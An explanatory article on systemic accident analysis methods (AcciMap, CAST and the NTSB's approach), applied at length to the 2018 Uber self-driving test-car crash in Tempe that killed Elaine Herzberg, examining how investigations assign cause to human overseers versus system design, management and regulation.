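# Systemic accident analysis of failures in automated and AI-assisted systems

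## Why investigations stop at the person watching the machine

Systemic accident analysis is a family of procedures for finding the causes of accidents in how people, technology, organisations and regulators interact. Investigators who use it treat the last human action before the harm as one event among several. Safety researchers developed it mainly for complex installations such as nuclear power plants. Investigators now also apply it to automated vehicles, hospital software and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step human direction. One such procedure is AcciMap, a diagram that places contributing factors on levels from the equipment up to government. Investigators who use another, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), treat an accident as a failure to keep a process under control. Software companies use the blameless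 postmortem, a written review that explains people's actions by what they knew at the time.

Many automated systems have an overseer, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it fails. The overseer may be a safety driver, a clinician or an engineer who approves an agent's actions. When such a system does harm, the overseer has, almost by definition, not prevented it, and investigators often give that as the cause. In one well-documented case, on the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself along a street in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The overseer in the driver's seat had been looking down towards her phone.

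### Facts, causes and the stop rule

An accident investigation produces facts, causes and recommendations. The facts come from recorders, wreckage, interviews and company files. The causes are a judgement about which of those facts mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, presents that judgement in a fixed form, with a statement of probable cause followed by contributing factors, which are conditions or decisions that made the accident more likely or worse. It then addresses recommendations to bodies that could act on them. Its final report on Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), carries a notice that the agency does not assign fault or blame and that US law bars such reports from civil actions for damages.

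Every event has earlier causes, so an investigator has to decide when a cause needs no further explanation. The rule they follow, whether explicit or tacit, is called a stop rule. Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who later devised AcciMap, observed that analysts tend to stop where information runs out, where they meet a familiar kind of abnormal event, or where they find something they know how to cure. An overseer's lapse is familiar because everyone's attention wanders, and it seems curable because an employer can retrain or dismiss the person at little cost. To trace causes further back, the investigator needs budgets, minutes and records of design discussions, which the company may not have kept.

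Ending an investigation at the operator can also serve someone's interests. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green imagines a state that wants a self-driving industry and lets a company test on public roads with little supervision. After a death, that state would have a strong incentive to end the inquiry at the driver.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, makes stopping at the overseer feel justified. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had learned how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more probable than people who had not. An investigator watching the video from inside a crashed car knows at which second the pedestrian will appear, but the overseer did not know that a pedestrian would appear. It is easy for the investigator to reason that the crash would not have happened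 if she had looked up, and then to treat her failure to look up as the explanation. Green takes a better question from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who asks why the person's action seemed reasonable to that person just before the accident. Hindsight bias makes a finding about an overseer look more complete than the evidence warrants, even when the finding is correct.

How far an investigator goes also depends on their model of how accidents happen. In an event-chain model, one event triggers the next until the harm occurs. In Green's chain for Tempe, Arizona's thin oversight led to Uber's failure to manage risk, which left the operator monitoring a reliable machine for long periods. This lowered the operator's vigilance, which led to the collision. Breaking any link would in principle have prevented the death, so the model gives no reason to favour one link over another. In practice,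 investigators focus most on the link nearest the harm. Green traces this habit to Heinrich's study of 75,000 industrial accidents in the 1920s, which attributed 88 percent of them to unsafe acts by people.

A system model starts from the safeguards and controls that should keep an activity safe and the way they depend on one another. In such a model, an accident can occur even when every component works as designed. Tempe fits this description fairly well. The car's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its braking logic ran as designed. The trouble came from the way separate decisions combined. Engineers could accept weaker automatic braking because a person would be watching, while managers could accept fewer people because the equipment had made their work simpler. An investigator who examines each decision separately may find a defensible reason for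 each.

An investigator using a system model still needs a stop rule, because they could trace connections as far as the electorate or the history of road design. But they now decide where to stop by choosing which levels to study, before the video has drawn attention to one person.

### Four questions for an accident report

A reader can test any accident report, whatever method its authors used, with four questions.

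1. On which system levels do its factors lie? A system level is a layer of the system under study, from equipment and front-line work through management to regulators and government.
2. Does it explain the overseer's lapse, or only record it?
3. Whom do its recommendations address?
4. Do those recommendations change the design of the system, or do they only instruct people?

The fourth question relies on a ranking of corrective actions that safety engineers and hospital safety programmes use in several versions. The strongest actions remove the hazard or redesign the equipment so that a human slip can no longer cause the harm. The middle group reduces the load on people or catches their errors, for example with a second person or a monitor that detects inattention. The weakest are new rules, training, warning signs and reminders. Reminders rank low because they work only if the person recalls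 them at the right moment, and recall and attention are what failed in the first place. A car that brakes by itself does so even if its occupant is tired. Green quotes the psychologist James Reason making the same point: "we cannot change the human condition, but we can change the conditions".

The ranking is a rule of thumb and does not measure results. A redesign can introduce new hazards, and training can be the right remedy when someone lacked a skill. The ranking still helps show whether a report's remedies match its diagnosis.

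### The crash in Tempe

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with radars, cameras, a lidar (a laser device that measures distance) and its own driving software, which was still in development. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, 49, was crossing Mill Avenue 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

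The software detected an object, sorted it into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"), assigned it a goal typical of that class, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind the final one, states that the software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. An object newly classed as a bicycle in a traffic lane could be given the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" was given no goal and treated as stationary. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so although she walked steadily across the road, the software never predicted that path.

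| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle, not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; class "other", stationary |
| 4.2 | Class "vehicle", stationary |
| 3.9 | Class "vehicle", travelling along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
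| 2.6 | Class "bicycle", stationary |
| 2.5 | Class "bicycle", travelling along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Class "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; braking delay begins |
| about 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
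| 0.02 | Operator steers left |

A correct classification would have helped only partly. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a pedestrian's path from their observed speed, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

The delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact was a deliberate feature, which Uber called action suppression. The company defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. If full permitted braking could still prevent the crash when the second ended, the software applied it. If not, the software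 sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and it did not brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because the developmental software might falsely detect hazards and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. Needless hard braking is also risky in traffic. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB did not link those crashes to false alarms.

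The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfectly working sensors, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In a closed-course replication by Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

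The system therefore relied heavily on the person in the driver's seat, whom the NTSB calls the vehicle operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to one person. Uber described this as an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as the second person and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017. By the night of the crash, she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

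Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB analysed the in-car video and found that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she glanced down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. According to Green, she has said she was on Slack, a workplace messaging app, as part of her job.

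Uber had a rule against using phones at the wheel, and breaking it meant dismissal. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes safety posters reading "It can wait" beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe, and records that operators did not sign the phone rule as a separate document. Operators also had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but Uber had no regular way of checking whether they did. A camera faced each operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule; Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the video of the Tempe operator, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

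The division employed 254 operators in Tempe and had no operational safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving vehicles with a person on board. A 2015 governor's order had set up an oversight committee for these vehicles, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A committee representative told investigators that many laws in other states "stifled innovation".

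### The finding, and the order of its parts

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the automated driving system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate means of dealing with their automation complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

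The report covers the levels of the system well, with findings on the braking logic, the operator, Uber's management, the state, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The causal statement is narrower. It omits NHTSA, although the NTSB criticised the agency's voluntary system of safety self-assessments at length. It also does not name the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo system, which a reader has to infer from the phrase about risk assessment.

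The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which it defined as a decline in performance that results from inadequate monitoring of an automated system. It drew on research in air traffic control, aviation, shipping and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable machine tends to make its overseer less attentive. The NTSB wrote of monitoring automation that humans "are very poor at this task". It also found that Uber's safety culture had helped create the conditions for the distraction. In a concurring statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg called Uber's management complacent too, saying it had withdrawn the second person because everything was going so well.

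Green objects that "automation complacency" explains nothing. He argues that the label attributes an invisible state to the operator, with the crash as the only evidence for it. He would say only that the operator had completed many uneventful laps with a reliable machine. His warning is fair when an investigator uses the term as a verdict. But the charge of circularity goes too far here, because the NTSB named conditions, such as a low failure rate, that researchers can vary in an experiment without waiting for an accident.

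None of the six recommendations directly concerns operators' conduct. Two were for NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them. Two were for Arizona to require an application before testing and have experts review it. One was for the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The last was for Uber to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks.

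It is harder to tell whether these recommendations change design, because they require organisations to plan and check, and their strength depends on what the plans contain. The strongest fixes after the Tempe crash came from Uber, which made them before the report appeared, following internal and external reviews and meetings with NTSB investigators. When testing resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, the Volvo braking system stayed on. Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it accounted for people crossing away from crosswalks. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began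 braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

The NTSB found the organisational causes, explained the lapse and directed its remedies at institutions, but it still ranked the operator first among the causes. Green finds this astonishing. He would rank the parties by how much time, knowledge and resources each had to prevent the death, which puts Uber far above an operator who had a few seconds to act. He also ranks Herzberg above the operator, because she could see the car coming and could have waited. He suspects that the NTSB was following an old convention in transport safety, under which the probable cause is the one closest to the accident and everything earlier is only a contributing factor. But he argues that the agency applied the convention unevenly, since Herzberg's step into the lane and the software's failure were just as close.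 He also expects most readers to remember only the first clause of the finding and to read it as blame, and prosecutors did charge the operator.

The case for the ranking begins with how long the operator had to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and respond, and could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious, because at the 0.92 g deceleration that police measured on that road, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in roughly 70 feet, which would leave nearer 2.7 seconds. The operator also knew the rule against phones, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds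 straight, which the NTSB called "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". She was not watching the road when she needed to brake, although Uber's design had made her the main safeguard in an emergency.

Green also disputes the calculation. He argues that, given the darkness, Herzberg's dark clothes and the dulling effect of the task, very few overseers of a reliable self-driving car would have avoided her even with their eyes on the road. He concludes that looking away made no difference. That claim is much stronger than his argument about ranking requires, and it is hard to reconcile with the distances.

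The disagreement depends on whom one compares the operator with. Her lapse looks decisive if the comparison is with an attentive driver, but the NTSB's own review of the research gives little reason to expect a driver to be attentive after 73 laps, alone and with nobody checking the video. Uber hardly checked, so it is unknown how many of her colleagues behaved as she did. The 18 it caught show only that she was not unique. Her lapse was also not enough by itself to cause a death, since she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash and nothing happened.

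The order in which the finding lists the causes is therefore a poor guide to preventing the next crash, and the NTSB did not follow it in its recommendations. The only remedy that follows from the probable cause alone is a more attentive operator, and Uber already had a rule, a training course and a poster to keep operators attentive.

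## AcciMap: tracing a crash from the road up to government

To make an AcciMap, the analyst writes each contributing factor in a box, places the box at a system level, and draws arrows from each factor to whatever it helped cause. The diagram does not rank the causes. In an AcciMap of the Tempe crash, the operator's glances at her phone and the Arizona governor's policy on testing appear at different levels of the same diagram. Neither is given priority, whereas the NTSB put the operator first in its statement of probable cause.

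### Why work drifts towards danger

Rasmussen came to the idea from control engineering. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When the researchers compared their results with accident records, they found they also had to study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally the laws meant to keep managers committed to safety.

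Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranged the people who control hazardous work in a stack of levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, and people at each level must interpret them for local conditions. Work logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass back up. Rasmussen treated the whole stack as a control system that should keep a dangerous process within safe limits, and he warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". He also noted that technology changes faster than management, and that legislation changes slowest.

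Rasmussen explained the failure of such a system as drift. Staff have some freedom in how they do a job and tend to use it to save effort, while managers press them to save money. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, intolerable workload and loss of safety. Pressure to cut costs and effort pushes work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so people can breach one without any visible effect, and the protections decay over time.

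In Rasmussen's account of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbours had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none of them could see how those decisions combined. An ordinary variation in one person's behaviour could then set off the accident. He argued that if that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have set it off later. He expected safety campaigns to help only for as long as someone kept up the pressure.

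Uber's decision to put one person in each car instead of two fits this pattern. But companies cut costs all the time, usually without an accident following, so an investigator who looks for drift after a crash will nearly always find some.

### Making the map

Rasmussen illustrated the method with a truck that left the road in snowy weather. Its tank ruptured and oil ran into a drinking-water reservoir. Above these events he placed the driver's planning, the transport company's schedules and the competition it faced, the rules for tank design, and the budget for road maintenance.

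The early descriptions of AcciMap gave only the outline of a procedure, according to Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. They list the ten steps of the latest guidance:

1. Decide the aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Collect the data.
3. Adapt the system levels to the case.
4. Draw an actor map, which shows the people and organisations with safety responsibilities on each level.
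5. Map the flow of events.
6. Identify the contributing factors.
7. Place each factor on the level of the actor it concerns.
8. Draw arrows between factors to show cause and effect.
9. Review and finish the diagram.
10. Have subject-matter experts review it.

Wong and Pawlicki demonstrate the steps on a partly invented radiotherapy error in which a patient received radiation 10 cm from the intended place. To keep the illustration short, they used only three levels, with the department's management at the top. Their map traces the error to a confusing data sheet and to the department's failure to consider how staff would read it. The map could not have shown a factor in the hospital's budget or in regulation, and they note that a fuller analysis would have included the hospital and regulatory levels.

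Once an organisation is on the actor map, the analyst has to consider how that organisation contributed, whether by acting or by failing to act. An overseer's lapse can go in the diagram too. The instructions in *Introduction to AcciMap*, from HPOG, a human-performance network in the oil and gas industry, list errors, rule violations, misunderstandings, fatigue and inattention among the factors for the level of human activity.

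None of the ten steps covers recommendations. Wong and Pawlicki take it as implied that the team will propose some, but the guidance includes no method for working out a remedy from a box in the diagram.

### The Tempe crash on eight levels

Neville Stanton, a human-factors engineer at the University of Southampton, drew an AcciMap of the Tempe crash for the RAC Foundation, a British charity that researches motoring policy. Britain then had investigation branches for air, sea and rail accidents but none for road accidents, and the foundation was leading a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton applied eight methods to the crash and recommended AcciMap. The NTSB had not finished its investigation, so he worked from its short preliminary report and press accounts.

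He used eight levels, adding national committees and international influences above the six Rasmussen had used for the truck. His actor map has 19 actors, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) down to the bicycle and the median strip. In a journal article also called *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues count 39 decisions, actions and events that led to the collision.

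One of the 39 is "driver intervenes too late". Read together with Stanton's commentary, the map offers two routes upward from that entry.

One route on the map goes through the design of the operator's job. She intervened late because she was only glancing at the road. This was partly because she was watching *The Voice*, a television talent show, on her phone, but her job also required her to monitor Uber's display and tag events on it. She worked alone on an eight-hour shift, under the testing programme Uber had developed for Arizona. The programme followed from Uber's decision to test on public roads, when companies were competing to release the first fully autonomous car. The top of the map shows a lack of international and national standards. Stanton writes that this left Uber with no technical guidance on interfaces, safety standards or testing regimes.

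The other route explains why the car was in Tempe. The operator's late intervention was possible because a test car was driving itself along Mill Avenue under the Arizona programme. Uber had planned to test in California, arguing that a car with a driver on board needed no test permit, but the state's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, where the legal framework allowed such tests on public roads. Stanton suggests that he may have done so because he expected economic growth from it.

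The route through the job is more useful than the Arizona route for preventing another crash, because Uber or a standards body could change almost every step on it. The Arizona route shows how a company could avoid a demanding regulator by moving to a more welcoming state, which matters for policy, but it explains much less about why the crash happened. A Californian permit would have protected a pedestrian in Herzberg's situation there only if its conditions had covered staffing or braking, and the map doesn't show what those conditions were.

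Stanton warned that details might change as the investigation went on, and several did. He attributed the lack of emergency braking to a single decision by Uber's engineers to disable the Volvo's own safety system and avoid an erratic ride. The NTSB's final report describes two decisions. Volvo and Uber said the system was disabled because of a technical conflict, and Uber separately delayed braking by one second because it feared erratic manoeuvres. The map omits this delay. Its entry "vehicle classifies object at 3rd attempt" also oversimplifies, because the software kept changing its classification. Stanton wrote that the road had no lighting, but the NTSB recorded street lights. He also listed the tagging task among the demands on the operator, but the tablet's data showed no interaction just before the crash.

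The map's largest gap is in its coverage of Uber's management. It records that the driver worked alone, but not that Uber had once used two. It has no entry for the in-car video that supervisors rarely reviewed, or for the missing safety plan and safety manager. Seven of the 39 entries concern Uber's dispute with California and its welcome in Arizona. The press had covered that dispute, while much of what is known about Uber's supervision of its operators comes from the NTSB's later factual reports. The map's balance therefore reflects the sources Stanton had in early 2019 as much as the causes of the crash.

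### Twenty-one recommendations

From the map, Stanton derived a table of potential recommendations, one group for each level. It contains 21.

| System level | Number | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International influences | 2 | International standards bodies | Write standards for vehicle automation and for road tests |
| National committees | 2 | National standards bodies | Write standards on the same two subjects |
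| Federal and state government | 3 | Governments | Pass laws on automation and on road tests; require test permits |
| Regulatory bodies and associations | 3 | Regulators | Enforce those laws and permits |
| Company management and local government | 5 | Uber (3), city planners (2) | Analyse the driver's tasks, the risks and the workload; fence off medians and improve lighting |
| Technical and operational management | 4 | Uber's engineers and operations managers | Run pilot studies; share tasks between two drivers; leave safety systems on; fit dual controls |
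| Driving processes | 1 | Drivers | Keep one driver's eyes on the road at all times |
| Equipment and environment | 1 | Drivers | Put phones in the glovebox before driving |

Twelve of the 21 recommendations are for organisations other than Uber, seven are for Uber's managers and engineers, and two concern the drivers' conduct. The ten entries on the top four levels cover only three subjects: vehicle automation, road tests and permits. Stanton repeats each subject for every body that would write, pass or enforce the rules. Counting each subject once leaves 14 distinct recommendations.

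The map covers the system levels well, with factors and remedies on all eight. It also partly explains the overseer's lapse, since a long shift alone with a second task is a reason for poor attention. But it omits how a reliable machine dulls the attention of the person watching it, which the NTSB discussed at length. Stanton himself says AcciMap does not specifically identify cognitive factors.

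Four of the remedies change the design of the car or the street: working safety systems, dual controls, fences and lighting. A fifth changes the staffing by adding a second driver. Four more ask Uber to carry out analyses and pilot studies, and their value depends on what Uber does with the results. The strength of the ten on standards, laws and permits depends on the rules that someone eventually writes. Only the two on drivers' conduct are plain instructions. In the journal article, Stanton and his co-authors add in passing that the pedestrian should use the designated crossing and avoid impairment by drugs, both very weak safety measures.

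Some of these remedies were sound even though the map had errors. Uber had already adopted two of them, working Volvo brakes and a second person in each car, before Stanton's report came out. This is only modest evidence for the method, because anyone who knew that the factory brakes were off and the operator was alone could have proposed both changes without a diagram. The recommendation for better lighting is based on the mistake about the street lights. The recommendations don't address the one-second delay, and they don't include checking whether Uber's operators are watching the road, which Uber had begun to do by then.

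### What the diagram leaves to the analyst

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that analysts decide which actors to include. The Tempe actor map has one box for the federal government and none for NHTSA, the federal regulator that the NTSB criticised. Analysts also decide which level each entry belongs on. Stanton and colleagues put the glovebox rule under equipment and environment, although it is an instruction to a person. A phone locker that had to be shut before the car would start would have been an equipment measure. These placements affect the result when someone counts the entries on each level to show how far up an investigation went.

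AcciMap also has no built-in set of categories. Stanton counts this partly as a strength, because analysts can use the method in any industry. But two analysts may give the same factor different names, or one may leave it out, which makes it hard to combine the results of many crashes. Stanton and colleagues respond that researchers have already built classification schemes for heavy-vehicle crashes and for led outdoor activities, along with a list of road-safety actors drawn from five countries. They argue that with a reliable scheme, investigators could combine many maps and see which actors and events recur. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of consistency, but it does not help with missing evidence. An analyst who had an excellent checklist but relied on newspaper articles would still not have known how rarely Uber's supervisors looked at the video.

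The arrows are harder to defend. Each one means that one thing helped to cause another, but an analyst can draw it without testing that claim. Some links can be tested. Volvo's simulation of the crash with its own brakes active is good support for an arrow from the disabled system to the collision. Nobody can rerun the governor's decision this way. An analyst can still ask whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one, but the answer is often unhelpful. This crash would not have happened without the move to Arizona, but it also would not have happened without the decision to build Mill Avenue. Stanton proposes a matrix to guide analysts in linking events, and the ten-step guidance ends with expert review. Both should remove careless arrows, though the reviewers will usually be judging the same evidence as the analyst.

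Entries near the top of a map can be too general to act on. One example is "Absence of ISO technical standard", since an analyst could list any number of absent things. The entry becomes useful only when someone says what the standard should have required. Stanton does so briefly in his table, where he suggests two testers in each vehicle and a head-up interface, which would keep information in the driver's line of sight. A binding rule on two testers would have changed what happened in Tempe. Wong and Pawlicki cite AcciMaps of hospital incidents, including dosing errors with a computerised ordering system. Some organisational factors in these studies are specific enough for a hospital manager to act on, such as a tolerance of missing patient identity checks and the lack of an effective process for responding to national safety alerts.

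*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019), a review of 73 articles that included 20 AcciMap studies, reports that even analysts using systemic methods find more contributing factors at the levels of equipment, staff and operating processes than at higher levels. More may go wrong at these lower levels, or investigators may have more records of what happens there. Stanton and colleagues favour the second explanation for roads, where current data come mainly from the bottom two levels, and they call for more data collection at higher levels.

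The Tempe evidence does not support Stanton's further conclusion that all the causes of a collision need attention to prevent a repeat. Volvo's simulation suggests that one change to the equipment would probably have saved Herzberg. His claim is more plausible for the whole class of crashes that badly run test programmes could produce, since working brakes in one company's cars would not fix staffing problems at another.

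An AcciMap is also static, so it cannot show the drift that is central to Rasmussen's theory. Stanton acknowledges this and says that showing drift would require a dynamic model. He also acknowledges that the method highlights decisions rather than the influences on them. For example, the box for eight-hour shifts with one driver records Uber's decision, but not what its managers believed about a lone operator's attention or what information could have shown them that they were wrong.

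## CAST: an accident as a failure of control and feedback

CAST explicitly covers the beliefs that an AcciMap leaves out. CAST is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). According to STAMP, accidents happen when the people and machines responsible for keeping an activity safe do not control it adequately.

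### From one control loop to a hierarchy

A household thermostat is a simple example of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, and the temperature of the room is the process it controls. The thermostat's current reading is its process model, the term for a human or machine controller's estimate of the state of the process. When the reading falls below the chosen setting, the thermostat switches the heating on, which is its control action. A sensor measures the result and sends it back as feedback, which updates the reading. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show the same loop for controllers in general and add a control algorithm, the rule that turns the process model into action.

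An accident can happen without any part breaking, because a controller that works perfectly will still do the wrong thing if its process model is wrong. For example, a thermostat mounted directly above a radiator will switch the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold. The sensor, switch and boiler all work, but the process model equates the temperature above the radiator with the temperature of the room. A more precise sensor wouldn't help, because it would still be measuring in the wrong place.

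Leveson accepted that event-chain models work well when a physical component fails. But she argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that they work poorly for software errors, complex human decisions and accidents that no single component's failure explains. Software does what its design prescribes, even in situations its designers never considered, and it does not wear out or break as physical parts do. In her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), Leveson asks engineers to shift their attention from making components reliable to enforcing limits on how the whole system behaves.

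Control loops can be stacked, so that the controller in one loop is itself controlled in another. In an Uber test car, the software controlled the car, and the operator controlled the software by taking over when necessary. Supervisors controlled the operator, managers set the conditions of the test, and regulators could restrict the company. At the higher levels, the control actions are staffing decisions, rules, permits and laws, and the feedback comes from audits, incident reports and video reviews. A map of these loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up, is called a control structure. It resembles Rasmussen's stack of levels, on which Leveson drew, but each line in it stands for a particular command or report. An investigator can therefore check whether that message existed, whether it arrived, and whether it was in time.

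Stanton summarises Leveson's scheme, which sorts failures in a control structure into three groups. First, controllers may fail to enforce a safety limit because nobody identified the hazard, the control algorithm does not prevent it, or two controllers do not coordinate. Second, a correct command may be lost, delayed or badly carried out. Third, feedback may be missing, late or wrong.

The disabled Volvo system is an example of poor coordination between two controllers of the same brakes. The NTSB reported that after the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances. The two systems did conflict, but engineers could resolve the conflict within months once the goal was to run both.

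### The questions for each controller

An investigator using CAST first states the loss and the hazard that led to it. A course assignment from MIT OpenCourseWare tells students to describe the hazard as a state of the whole system and not to mention the behaviour of individual components such as software or pilots. For the Tempe crash, the hazard could be that a test car is heading for a person without slowing or steering away. An investigator who instead wrote "the operator is not watching the road" would be blaming one component before analysing the accident.

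The investigator then draws the control structure, including each controller's responsibilities, and examines the controllers one at a time. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to establish about each of them:

- its safety responsibilities
- its unsafe control actions, which can include failing to act
- the context that explains those actions
- the flaws in its process model that contributed to them.

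The notes describe the aim as moving from "who" to "why". The investigator finishes by proposing changes to the control structure.

The list also works as a stop rule, because an investigator who follows the procedure has to answer every item before finishing the analysis of the operator. "Failed to monitor the driving environment" answers only the second item. Similarly, "inadequate oversight" describes an unsafe action by managers, and the investigator still has to find out what the managers thought was happening in the cars.

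### Tempe as a control structure

Stanton's report on the Tempe crash contains eight analyses, one of which uses CAST. It maps a control structure from Volvo and the international standards bodies at the top down to the street, and marks control flaws at every level. Volvo let Uber disable its safety system. Governments had no rules for assessing the risks of road tests, Uber's training and procedures did not guard against phone use, and the car gave its operator no warning of the pedestrian. The entry for Volvo improves on Stanton's AcciMap, which attributes the disabled brakes only to Uber's engineers. The NTSB later confirmed that Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way.

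Other entries are weaker. For example, one control failure Stanton lists is that the police did not detect and arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs, but nothing in the evidence suggests that they had an opportunity to do so.

The analysis also barely explains the operator's lapse. Her entry reads "no braking". Stanton says that a CAST analysis first maps the control structure and then studies key people in it more closely, but he published only the first stage for Tempe. He drew his recommendations from the AcciMap, so the CAST analysis has none.

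Stanton concluded that the flaws in Tempe were mainly in control and much less in feedback. That was a fair reading of his sources, but the NTSB later found that alerts, video checks and safety plans, all forms of feedback, were missing or rare. The NTSB's findings are enough to draft the second stage that Stanton's analysis lacks for four of the controllers.

| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Process model | Context |
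|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch the road and the car; take over in an emergency | Looked down; did not brake before the impact | Probably that the car would cope or would alert her | Alone; 73 earlier laps; no timely alert; nobody checking the video; a phone rule she knew |
| Driving software | Drive the route and avoid obstacles | Did not brake or sound an alert while there was time to avoid the crash | An object standing still or moving along the next lane | Lost the object's history at each change of class; Volvo's brakes off; design relied on the operator |
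| Uber's management | Assess the risks of testing; supervise operators | Removed the second person; seldom reviewed video; tested with weakened braking | An attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take over in time | Wanted more cars on the road; no safety department; little information on phone use |
| Arizona's transport department | Oversee vehicle testing on the state's roads | Required no application or safety plan | Probably that a person in the car was safeguard enough | Governor's orders required no applications; no federal standards for automated driving |

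Some of the process models are better supported than others. The software's model is the best documented, because the car logged each classification and predicted path. Uber's model comes from the NTSB's finding that the company's approach to emergencies assumed an attentive operator. The operator's model is a guess that fits her behaviour. Arizona's model is inferred from a governor's order of 1 March 2018, which required a written statement about safety and legal compliance only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber kept an operator in the car, so it submitted no statement.

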